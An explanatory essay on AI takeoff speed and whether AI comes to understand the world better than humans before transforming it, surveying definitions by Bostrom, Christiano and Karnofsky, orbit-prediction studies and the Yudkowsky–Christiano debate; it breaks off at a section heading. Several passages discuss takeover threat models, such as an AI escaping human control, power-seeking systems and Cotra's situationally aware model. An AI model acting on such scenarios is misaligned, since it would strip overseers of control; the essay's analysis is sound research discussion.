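# Takeoff speed and whether AI understands the world better than humans before it transforms it

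## What hard takeoff, soft takeoff and transformative AI mean

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff lasts from minutes to months, and a soft takeoff lasts years or longer. Researchers have argued for about two decades over which to expect. The answer matters because a slower takeoff would give governments more time to respond to new systems and engineers more time to test them.

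The question of takeoff speed usually comes with a question about order. In the *understanding first* order, AI comes to understand the world better than people do before changing it on a large scale. In the *transformation first* order, AI makes changes on that scale while people still understand the world better in important respects.

In a scenario where understanding comes first, a company trains a system in March that is about as good at designing AI as the company's own engineers. The company has the system design a successor, which then designs the next model. By June the newest system understands biology, markets and military planning better than any person or institution. Outside the data centre almost nothing has changed, and the world economy is still growing at about 3 per cent a year. The upheaval comes later, when the system acts or people act on its advice.

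In a scenario where transformation comes first, firms spend fifteen years handing work to AI systems that write software, run experiments and steer machines. Output grows by 10 per cent a year, then by 25, and whole professions disappear. The systems still misjudge things that an experienced person gets right, such as which research questions deserve attention or how a government will react to a threat, and people still make those judgements. A system that understands the world better than people do arrives after AI has already transformed the economy.

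People who tell such stories tend to attach a speed to each. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of a 2021 debate, describes a soft takeoff in which investment and ability rise without huge jumps. By the time artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can) arrives, the world already looks strange and output has grown wildly for several years. In its hard takeoff, AGI arrives as a phase change. These descriptions combine a claim about how long takeoff lasts with a claim about the order of events, and the standard definitions differ in how much of each they include.

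### How researchers define takeoff

The older usage goes back to an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Matthew Barnett collects the competing definitions and treats "hard takeoff" and "foom" as two names for Yudkowsky's position, in which a single AI quickly reaches a level of competence that the rest of the world cannot control. Yudkowsky proposed that this would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version is better at making further improvements, though he later suggested that a hard takeoff does not require it. A soft takeoff could then be any takeoff that is not hard.

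Hanson argued against a hard takeoff, but in Barnett's account, he thinks machine intelligence could make world output double within months. He denied that one project, or a handful, would pull far ahead of everyone else. Two people on opposite sides of the "hard takeoff" debate could therefore both expect enormous economic change within a year.

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom dropped most of this vocabulary and classified takeoffs by how long they last. He measures from the point when a machine is roughly at human level to strong superintelligence, which he defines as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. His moderate category includes some hard takeoffs, such as one lasting six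 months, and some soft ones, such as one lasting six years.

Other authors use different durations. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) calls a takeoff hard if it lasts days at most and soft if it lasts "many months", but concedes that there is no precise boundary. The end points of a takeoff are defined even more loosely. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

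Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) gives a more definite test based on economic output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without that earlier four-year doubling. Christiano adds that, in a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

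"Slow" is a misleading word for what this test describes. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* shows why with a simple model. In it, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so world output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays constant at 1, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output also reaches 1, because the total then goes from 2 to 4 in a year. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01, so total output has grown by a factor of 1.98, just short of doubling. If human output instead grows at 3 per cent a year, the factor rises to about 2.2. The takeoff then counts as slow by Christiano's test, even though AI has gone from about 1 per cent of the economy to about half of it in four years.

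If AI output instead rises tenfold each year and human output is again constant, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. The economy has then grown by about 12.5 per cent over the preceding four years, rather than doubling, so the takeoff is fast. In this model, takeoff is fast whenever AI output multiplies by more than about three each year, and slow otherwise.

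### Speed, continuity and concentration

The speed of a takeoff is different from its continuity, though the two are easy to confuse. Katja Grace of AI Impacts treats a discontinuity as an advance that lifts some measure of progress well above what past progress would suggest, and she measures its size in years of earlier progress. Barnett defines a continuous takeoff as the opposite case, in which the development of powerful AI roughly follows the extrapolated trend. An AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA also covers continuity and speed under separate headings.

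A continuous takeoff can be very fast. An ability that doubles every month stays on trend while growing about four-thousandfold in a year. A slow takeoff can also include a jump, if one discovery brings ten years' worth of progress overnight and the next twenty years bring little. Whether a takeoff counts as continuous also depends on which past trend the forecaster extrapolates. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes that someone who extrapolated the progress of the 1700s would have badly underestimated the 1800s.

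Concentration describes how evenly the new abilities spread across projects and owners. Yudkowsky pictured one system outpacing the rest of the world, while Hanson pictured a whole economy of machines speeding up together. Eric Drexler, also in Barnett's survey, expects modular AI, in which separate systems each do their own task better than any single system could do all of them. That could happen quickly or slowly. It also makes it harder to say whether AI will understand the world better than humans before transforming it, because a large collection of these systems might hold more knowledge than humanity does even if no single one understands the world as well as a person.

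### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition appears in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

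Because that leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which an AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at about human cost, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs in the world or for more than half of world wages.
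- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The rough and detailed definitions date different events. A system could meet the detailed definition's clause on jobs on the day it first ran, before it had replaced any workers, because the clause only requires an ability. The rough definition requires an effect, since the AI must be one that "precipitates a transition". Karnofsky grants that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks that whatever meets the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too. Because the question is which event comes first, this report uses "transformative AI" to mean AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, and dates it by when that effect occurs.

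Open Philanthropy used "transformative AI" to mean an extreme change. It later published a short note only to stress this, because many people use "transformative technology" or "fourth industrial revolution" for something much smaller. Karnofsky did not require the AI to have broad abilities. He meant the term to be less restrictive than AGI or superintelligence, and to cover systems that lack many human abilities. One of his examples is an AI that speeds up a few highly important areas of science and is limited everywhere else.

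Many forecasters define transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). Anyone can use national accounts to check whether growth has reached that rate. If growth started at 3 per cent a year, it would rise to about 30 per cent, and world output would double roughly every two years and eight months.

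A definition based on growth, however, leaves out some of what Karnofsky wanted to include. A government that used AI to watch and control a whole population might change civilisation permanently without making it richer. An AI that killed everyone would transform the world but produce no growth. Ajeya Cotra, who built a well-known forecasting model for Open Philanthropy, applies the growth threshold to what software could do rather than to its actual effect. She counts software as transformative if it would cause the tenfold acceleration, assuming that people used it wherever it was profitable. Software could meet that definition years before growth accelerated.

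### Two clocks and two dates

Definitions of takeoff also differ in whether they measure AI's abilities or its effects. Bostrom measures how long a rise in intelligence takes. AI Impacts describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Tobias Baumann, also included in Barnett's survey, would track the share of world economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems. He prefers this to a threshold such as "human level" because he expects AI to surpass people in some domains but not in others.

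In 2017, Sarma wrote that takeoff speed refers to how fast the AI's intelligence changes, and that people are wrong to picture an "intelligence explosion" as a violent upheaval in society. He concluded that a hard takeoff would disrupt the world less than a soft one, because a far more intelligent system would act with better information and more skill. This holds only if, as he assumes, the designers have given the system goals in line with human values and those goals don't change. He also takes for granted that the AI understands the world better than humans before it transforms it, since the careful actions he imagines come from a system that has already surpassed people.

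Nine years later Sarma and colleagues distinguished three stages. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people build it into widely used products and workflows. Last, it begins to affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. The deployment lag, the time between a system being able to do something and the world changing because of it, can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A capable enough AI might also shorten the lag by helping with its own deployment. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right, because they are predicting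 different stages.

Let *U* be the date when AI's understanding of the world passes that of humans, and let *T* be the date when AI has transformed the world. The question is whether *U* comes before *T*. Neither date is exact. A transformation can take generations, as the industrial revolution did, and AI may overtake people in chemistry long before it does so in politics, so *U* depends a lot on what counts as understanding. But the dates can be far enough apart that their order is clear, as in the two opening stories.

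### Whether a definition settles the order

A definition settles whether *U* or *T* comes first if every case that meets it has the same order. Under Bostrom's definition, a takeoff ends with a machine far more intelligent than all of humanity combined, so *U* falls no later than the end of the takeoff. The definition doesn't constrain *T*. An industrial revolution could hardly happen within a three-day takeoff, so *T* would fall either before or after it. A fast takeoff therefore tends to make the order clear-cut, but doesn't determine which comes first.

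Christiano's test constrains *T* instead, because an economy that doubles in a year has surely changed beyond recognition. The test doesn't cover what the machines responsible understand. Under either author's definitions, and at either speed, it is easy to construct a case where AI understands the world better than humans before transforming it, and a case where the transformation comes first.

| Definition | A case of understanding first | A case of transformation first |
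|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, fast | AI matters little until it reaches human level, becomes superintelligent in a weekend, and remakes the world afterwards. | AI below human level spends twenty years remaking industry. Then one system goes from human level to superintelligence in a weekend. |
| Bostrom, slow | Laws keep ever better systems in the laboratory, where they overtake human understanding before the economy changes much. | Firms put human-level systems to work everywhere during the decades that it takes to build much better ones. |
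| Christiano, slow | A superhuman system needs years to build factories and robots, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. | AI with large gaps in its knowledge drives the four-year doubling, and better AI comes later. |
| Christiano, fast | A superhuman system expands industry so quickly that output doubles in a year without warning. | Machines with narrow skills build copies of themselves and double output in a year, while people still understand the world better. |

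Some of these cases are more likely than others. They show only that, whichever definition we choose, we still need an argument about which order to expect. This is also true of Yudkowsky's older usage, because a single system could escape human control in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

The economic test has another weakness in the hard takeoff scenario that worries people most, where world output stays on its usual path until the day an AI destroys civilisation. Yudkowsky expects something close to this. Output would never double in a year, because there would soon be no economy left to measure, so someone who used Christiano's test to date the transformation would miss it. Barnett calls a future without very rapid growth "no takeoff", which, taken literally, would include this one.

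Christiano expects weaker AI systems to have radically transformed the world before anyone builds powerful AGI. He argues that people will build a slightly worse version of a technology before the real thing, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. He presents this as his main disagreement with those who expect a fast takeoff. Many readers have since taken it as part of what "slow takeoff" means. If the term is used that way, the claim that a slow takeoff would transform the world before powerful AGI arrives is true almost by definition and is no longer a prediction.

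Even then, Christiano's view does not imply that AI will transform the world before it understands the world better than humans do. An AI slightly weaker than an incredibly intelligent one could already understand the world better than any human, and if that AI transformed the world, understanding would still have come first. The conclusion also requires that the AI that transforms the world is still below humans in important respects, and neither his test nor his comparison with worse versions of a technology establishes that.

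## What it would mean for AI to understand the world better than humans

The date when AI surpasses human understanding depends on what counts as understanding, which humans AI has to beat, and how many subjects it has to beat them in. People use "understanding" for at least five abilities, and a machine can be far ahead of us in one and far behind in another.

Breadth of knowledge means knowing many facts. For malaria, these include the name of every drug, the right dose for a child and the regions where the parasite has become resistant. Accuracy of prediction means being right about what will happen. A program might use rainfall, temperature and past cases to forecast next month's malaria cases in each district more accurately than the health ministry's statisticians.

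Understanding causes means knowing what produces an outcome. Someone who knows that mosquitoes spread malaria can work out what will happen to malaria cases if a town drains its marsh, even if no town has done so before. A program that has learned only that cases rise after rain can't work this out, however good its monthly forecasts are.

The ability to discover is different again, because people can learn from a textbook what they could never have found out for themselves. Any schoolchild can now learn that mosquitoes carry malaria, but Ronald Ross, an army surgeon, spent years dissecting mosquitoes in the 1890s before he could show it.

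The last ability is awareness of one's own situation and of how power works. A program that advises a health ministry would have this ability if its plans took into account that it is a program, that certain officials can switch it off, and that a minister worries more about an outbreak in an election year.

An epidemiologist who forecasts outbreaks well usually also knows a good deal about their causes, so for epidemiologists the word "understanding" can cover both abilities. In AI systems these abilities can develop separately, and AI could surpass humans in each at a different time.

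### Epistemic efficiency

Yudkowsky calls the kind of understanding that shows in good estimates "epistemic efficiency". *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, defines an AI as epistemically efficient relative to you in a domain if you can't predict which way its estimates in that domain will be wrong.

Suppose an AI estimates that a bridge will cost £400 million, and it costs £500 million. The AI may still be efficient if the extra cost came from a flood that nobody could have foreseen. It is inefficient if you could have said beforehand that £400 million was too low, perhaps because the AI always underestimates the cost of bridges, or because you knew about soft ground that it had missed.

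Share prices, similarly, are often wrong, but few investors can tell in advance whether a given price is too high or too low. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the stock market as a real example of something smarter than any one person over a fairly broad domain.

Instrumental efficiency applies the same idea to action. An AI is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always satisfies its own preferences at least as well as the best strategy you can think of. Arbital describes an agent with both kinds of efficiency, relative to all of humanity and in every domain, as "almost surely superintelligent".

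Epistemic efficiency sets a demanding standard for estimates, but it doesn't require an AI to understand causes or discover anything. It also doesn't strictly require the AI to be better than the person it is compared with. A program that always copied the world's best forecaster would be efficient relative to that forecaster, because the forecaster could never spot an error in its estimates.

### Universality

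Christiano's notion of universality grew out of a problem with supervising AI. If a system knows something relevant that its overseer doesn't, it could act on that knowledge in ways the overseer can't judge. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define an overseer who is better informed than the system in every respect. The overseer might be a person with AI assistants, or a person who judges a debate between AI systems.

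"Better informed" is hard to define. Christiano points out that nobody could meet the obvious definition, which is having more accurate beliefs than someone else about every quantity. Suppose someone rolls a fair die and hides the result. Ann knows nothing more, so her best estimate is 3.5. Ben has heard, correctly, that the number is even, so his estimate is 4. If the number is 2, Ben's estimate is worse than Ann's even though he is better informed.

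Christiano therefore defines the comparison from the point of view of an observer. Let Carol be someone who knows that Ben has had a reliable hint but doesn't know what it was. If she hears that Ann's estimate is 3.5 and Ben's is 4, she will expect 4. In general, write E for the observer's expectations and E₁ and E₂ for the two sets of beliefs. Then E₁ dominates E₂ if, for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

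E[*X* | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[*X*] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

Whatever the two sets of beliefs turn out to be, the observer who learns both adopts the first, because it already contains everything useful in the second.

To apply this to a machine, someone has to work out what the machine believes. If we assume a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its moves that it believes a certain line of play is won for Black. Christiano's harder example is a program that simulates a room containing two people, Alice and Bob, atom by atom. Although the program works only with atoms, its results may imply a great deal about Alice and Bob. He requires the overseer to match the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to the program, including beliefs about Alice and Bob. Because a program's beliefs can be arbitrarily sophisticated, he also lets the overseer's power grow with the program's. An overseeing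 method is universal if, for every program, it yields an overseer whose answers dominate the program's beliefs.

The same dominance relation can test whether AI understands the world better than humans. If an AI's answers dominate the beliefs of every human expert, there is no point in also consulting the experts. This test requires more than broad knowledge, since an AI fails it if a nurse knows even one fact that the AI lacks. The test also covers only what the AI reveals, so an AI that knew everything but lied would fail.

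Domination also depends on the observer. Christiano notes that a debate with Alice as judge can't be universal from his own perspective unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. An AI company that had tested its system for a year might therefore date the moment AI overtook humans much earlier than a government that had never seen the tests would.

### Strategic and situational awareness

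Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) calls an AI system strategically aware if the models it uses for planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the world around it. This standard doesn't compare the AI with humans. An AI could understand that money and access to computers would help it reach its goals and still be a much worse judge of politics than an experienced senator.

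Situational awareness is closely related, but it concerns the system's own position. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra imagines a model called Alex that can reason very well about being a machine-learning model, how its designers trained it, and their psychology. Alex acquires this awareness and a broad understanding of how the world works while still in the laboratory, before many copies of it are deployed and transform science.

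In Cotra's story, understanding comes first, but she chose that order to keep the story simple. She also assumed that earlier AI had not yet sped up science or the economy very much. She thinks progress will more likely be slower, with different models doing different jobs and the leading systems learning from use over many years. In that case, awareness might develop while the transformation is already under way.

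### A chess engine and a weather model

The chess engine Stockfish plays far better than any human. No grandmaster can reliably predict the direction of error in its evaluation of a position or find a better move, so within chess it is efficient in both of Arbital's senses. It can also handle positions that nobody has ever played. But it uses no facts from outside the game, and it doesn't represent its opponent as a person who might be tired or bluffing. If being better than humans in any one domain counts as understanding the world better, then AI reached that point decades ago.

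A machine-learned weather model is a more interesting case because it models part of the real world. It learns from decades of weather records, so nobody has to program the equations of moving air into it. It takes in the present state of the atmosphere, predicts the state a few hours later, and repeats the step until it has a forecast for next week. If its forecasts beat those of every meteorologist and those of the physics simulations that weather services run on supercomputers, it would predict the weather better than humanity can with its best tools.

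It's less clear whether the model would also grasp the causes of weather. A huge volcanic eruption could dim sunlight in a way that has no match in the records. A meteorologist can reason that less sunlight would cool the land and that colder land would weaken the monsoons. The model could do something similar if it had learned how sunlight drives the movement of air, but if it had learned only which weather patterns tend to follow which, its forecasts might be badly wrong. We couldn't use its scores on ordinary days to tell which it had learned. We would have to test it under conditions unlike any in its training data, or examine its internal workings.

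### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind on planets, where people already know the right answer. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his laws also apply to many things besides planets. The test was whether an AI that learns to predict orbits also learns the Newtonian laws that explain them.

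They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions either every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next position, using 109 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

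The researchers tested whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics by giving it new tasks with very little data. In Newtonian mechanics, everything about an orbit follows from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. A model that had learned this should easily learn to predict other quantities that depend on them. The researchers made 100 data sets of such quantities, with 100 examples in each, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

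The team then trained the model to predict the force on a planet. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with about 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity implied by the model's predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one body's mass but not on distance. The same method recovered the correct law all five times from the predictions of a simple program that used the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was feasible.

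A second experiment, on the board game Othello, suggests that such models instead learn enough about a system to predict its next step. When a model that had learned to predict moves went on to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a trial with three general-purpose language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they supplied 450 positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. The models had trained on large amounts of text about physics and knew enough to state Newton's law, but they mostly failed to apply it to an unlabelled case. Five solar systems are a small sample, though, and the result may not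 hold for later models.

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that on basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go". This matters beyond astronomy because scientists already use predictive models for proteins and possible drugs, where there is no known equivalent of Newton's laws to check them against.

### The reply to the orbit study

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to choices in the model's design. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random code, so at the start of training the model had no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Training only partly taught it which bins were neighbours. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the trained model's codes, the fit had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as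 four blurred clouds. With distances represented this inaccurately, the model could hardly have found a law that depends on them.

They trained new models on the coordinates themselves, in a simpler setting with one planet and one time interval. They also added noise during training, which taught the models to recover from small errors. Then they varied how many past positions a model could use:

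| Past positions the model can use | Fit for the force on the planet (R²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

These figures measure how accurately the researchers could read each quantity from the model's internal values. Given a long history of positions, the model fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, as Kepler did. Given only two positions, it computed something very close to Newton's force.

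The models with longer histories also predicted more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than working out the forces step by step. Anyone who judged these models by accuracy alone would have picked the one that represented the force less well.

The reply explains much of the original result but doesn't overturn it. Liu and colleagues looked for forces inside the network, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network relied on Newtonian mechanics in a new task. A network can contain a quantity without using it elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also supplied much of the physics themselves. They chose two past positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two, and they knew to look for force. They acknowledge that their method requires this kind of prior knowledge and that the network never outputs a law.

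Liu raises a more basic objection in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*. People can predict where a thrown ball will land, but hardly any of them do it by solving Newton's equations. If we still say they understand how balls fly, we shouldn't require a machine to use Newton's equations before we say the same of it. Several models of the world can fit the same facts equally well, and only more varied tasks will distinguish them. For example, extending an ellipse predicts a planet's orbit but fails for chaotic motion, where Newton's laws still apply.

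That seems right for balls and planets, but it also implies that understanding causes matters more when the world is changing. A transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution would create conditions that no past record covers. A system that had learned only the patterns of the old world could predict better than people before the transformation but worse during it.

### A test of discovery

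The orbit studies tested whether a model learns a known law. Discovery is harder to test because today's language models were trained on text about the famous discoveries. Panchekha, in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, disguised the problem to get around this. He simulated 30 years of motion for two planets like Earth and Mars and recorded about 15,000 observations from the first planet, roughly ten times as precise as those Kepler used. He removed the labels, told ChatGPT Pro that the numbers came from a "nanocircuit" experiment, and asked it to find the simple geometrical rule behind them.

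In 67 minutes, ChatGPT Pro tried many mathematical techniques and reached a model equivalent to planets moving in circles around the sun, roughly what Copernicus proposed, but it never reached Kepler's ellipses. When Panchekha told it the answer, it spent another 41 minutes on the data and accepted that the answer was better than its own.

This was one informal trial of one system, and Panchekha concedes that he may have made the task too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere. The trial doesn't show that AI can't make discoveries, but its design is useful because it separates finding a law from remembering one. The trial also shows that recognising a good explanation can be easier than producing it.

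### Which humans, and in how many domains

AI could understand the world better than a typical person, better than the best expert in each field, or better than humanity as a whole with its institutions and tools. These standards are far apart. A typical person knows little about bridges and an expert can design one, but no single person knows everything that goes into an airliner. That knowledge is spread across thousands of engineers, their computer files and their factories.

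Whether AI understands the world better than humanity as a whole depends on which tools count as humanity's. Weather services use supercomputers, and scientists increasingly use AI. If humanity's tools include the most advanced AI, AI can never understand the world better than humanity does, because whatever it knows already counts as part of humanity's understanding. The comparison makes sense only if humanity's tools include telescopes, laboratories and ordinary software but not the AI systems being compared.

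The number of domains required matters just as much, and can change which comes first even when the history is the same. Imagine that AI reaches the level of the best experts in software in year 2, in biology in year 5 and in politics in year 10, and that it transforms the world in year 6. If "better than humans" means better in any of these domains, understanding comes four years before the transformation. If it means better in most of them, understanding comes one year before. If it means better in all of them, understanding comes four years after.

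Now suppose that AI passes a typical person somewhat earlier, in years 1, 3 and 7, and humanity as a whole somewhat later, in years 4, 8 and 14. The date when AI's understanding passes that of humans could then be any of nine:

| AI has to be better than | In any domain | In most domains | In all domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| a typical person | year 1 | year 3 | year 7 |
| the best expert in each field | year 2 | year 5 | year 10 |
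| humanity with its institutions and tools | year 4 | year 8 | year 14 |

The transformation happens in year 6, so understanding comes before it in five of these cases and after it in four. Two people could therefore agree on every event in this history and still disagree about which came first.

Another weakness of "most domains" is that the answer depends on how we count domains. If we divide politics into diplomacy, elections and law, and AI masters all three in year 10, there are five domains instead of three. AI is ahead in only two of the five when the transformation comes, so understanding no longer comes first.

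A sensible standard is that AI understands the world better than humans once it can outdo the best experts in each field that affects how a transformation goes, such as science, engineering, economics, politics and war. It must do so in unfamiliar conditions as well as familiar ones. Outdoing humans in any one domain is too weak a test, since Stockfish already plays chess better than any human, but requiring literally every domain would let one farmer's knowledge of his own fields delay the date forever. The best experts are also easier to compare with AI than humanity as a whole is, because an expert and an AI can attempt the same problem.

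In the example, that happens in year 10, four years after the transformation. The choice of standard would matter much less if AI passed the experts in every field within the same few weeks, as many people who expect a hard takeoff think it will.

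## The argument that hard takeoff puts understanding first

Anyone who expects understanding to come first has to explain why AI would overtake human experts so quickly, and also why earlier, weaker AI would not already have transformed the world. Yudkowsky gives his answers in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written discussion in which he went through Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* section by section. He doesn't number his premises there, but they fit together like this:

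1. Below some threshold of generality, AI changes the world very little.
2. Once AI passes the threshold, it crosses the range of human ability quickly.
3. Laws and institutions hold back every system too weak to get round them.
4. So the first AI to transform the world already understands it better than people do.

Generality here is the ability to master new kinds of problem, beyond those that a system's designers or its training prepared it for.

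Suppose that AI passes the threshold in January 2040 and transforms the world two years later. If it understands the world better than the best experts within three months, understanding comes first by at least 21 months. If that takes ten years, the transformation comes first by eight years. A hard takeoff matters to the argument because it shortens the time AI takes to overtake the experts.

The claims about weak AI and about institutions are meant to rule out a transformation before the crossing is over. Each can partly substitute for the other, because AI that isn't useful would change little even without laws, and so would useful AI that the law kept out of use. A counterexample needs an AI that is still below the experts, useful on an enormous scale and free to operate.

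### Chimpanzees and humans

A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's and has much the same parts. The two lineages separated six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Humans have since built cities and landed on the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing similar. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of our "brain tech" and less than 10 per cent of our impact. If AI develops in the same way, a slight improvement would take a system across the threshold from the equivalent of a chimpanzee, fascinating to scientists but useless to a business, to the equivalent of a human.

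Yudkowsky's explanation is that human brains are general. Our ancestors survived by chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting each other. They didn't need metallurgy or nuclear physics, so natural selection can't have prepared the brain for each of those subjects separately. Yet people with the same kind of brain later built nuclear power stations. Evolution also had time to add only a modest number of genes. He infers that a few changes to an ape's brain must have opened up a huge range of subjects at once.

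In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short 2018 post, Christiano calls this the best argument for a fast takeoff but thinks the analogy is weak. Evolution favours traits that help individuals leave descendants, and the power of large groups of humans was almost a fluke, a side effect of those traits. Evolution also doesn't plan ahead, so it wouldn't have selected chimpanzees for scientific ability even if science would eventually have helped them.

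Qualities that nobody selects for can change abruptly. A carmaker that cares only about speed might bring out an engine that happens to be half as loud as the last one. Once buyers start paying for quietness, engines will probably get a little quieter each year. AI developers select for usefulness, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow fairly steadily. In his view, the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would, unlike a chimpanzee, be so useful that in the world of 2018 it would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else.

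Yudkowsky accepts that aiming at generality should change the curve to some extent. But he objects that Christiano has given a reason why AI might not repeat the human jump without showing what path it will follow instead. Evolution came across a small change with an enormous effect, whatever it was selecting for, so AI developers could come across one too.

Yudkowsky also offers cases where people did aim at usefulness. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of its ideas was handling a tenth of its transactions, and no forerunner with 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas has a tenth of Amazon's market value. But Bitcoin and Amazon are both single winners in markets where customers flock to the leader. Yudkowsky concedes that a whole industry, such as AI, may well make money on the way to its final achievement.

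The chimpanzee comparison shows that a small change can make many subjects understandable at once, which supports the claim that AI will cross the human range quickly. It is much weaker evidence that AI will be useless just before that change, because companies have a strong incentive to make AI useful, while evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also took part in the 2021 discussions, examined Christiano's reply. He asked whether simple changes to chimpanzees would have made them much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. If developers overlook such a change for years, finding it could cause a sudden jump in capability, even though they were aiming at usefulness all along.

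A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* replied to Ngo that simple changes must have existed, since humans did evolve, and that the question is whether we should expect people to miss them. The commenter also doubted that we could learn much about takeoff speed from whether people will keep pursuing every such change to their AI systems. Ngo called the arguments on all sides speculative, and working through them made him only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

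It is also unclear how much of the gap between humans and apes comes from individual cleverness. A person who grew up alone in a forest, without language or teachers, would not build a nuclear power station. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* raises the possibility that humans pulled ahead mainly because they could share innovations across a population. It describes the argument from apes as weak for now and lists what would strengthen it, such as evidence that individual humans far surpass apes on measures of thinking that evolution was at least indirectly selecting for.

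If human abilities come mostly from culture, today's AI may already be past the threshold that mattered for our ancestors, because language models learn from an enormous written record of human culture. AI may also have a similar threshold of its own. A population of AI systems that could make discoveries, test them and pass them on without human help might progress much faster than one that could only learn what people had already written down.

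Christiano thinks AI will become general well before it becomes transformative. Generality is so valuable that designers will accept higher cost or lower speed to get it, so the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky finds this "very plausibly true" but doubts that the weakness would last. A laboratory with an exciting result could soon give the system a hundred times as much computing power. The system might also have skills that apes lacked when they first began to think deeply, such as writing code and doing exact arithmetic.

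The claim that weak AI changes little has the advantage of being falsifiable. In a comment in *paulfchristiano's shortform*, Christiano points out that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff also predicts that AI will not transform the world before AGI. He suggests that such a person must expect less than about $10 trillion of impact from those earlier systems. Any large impact from them would then be evidence against a fast takeoff.

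*AGI is not a milestone* argues that no threshold of ability has special significance and that AGI will have no immediate impact on the world. If even AGI changes little for years, AI has more time to overtake the experts before the transformation, so the second claim does not help those who expect transformation first.

### Whether AI research is like a nuclear pile

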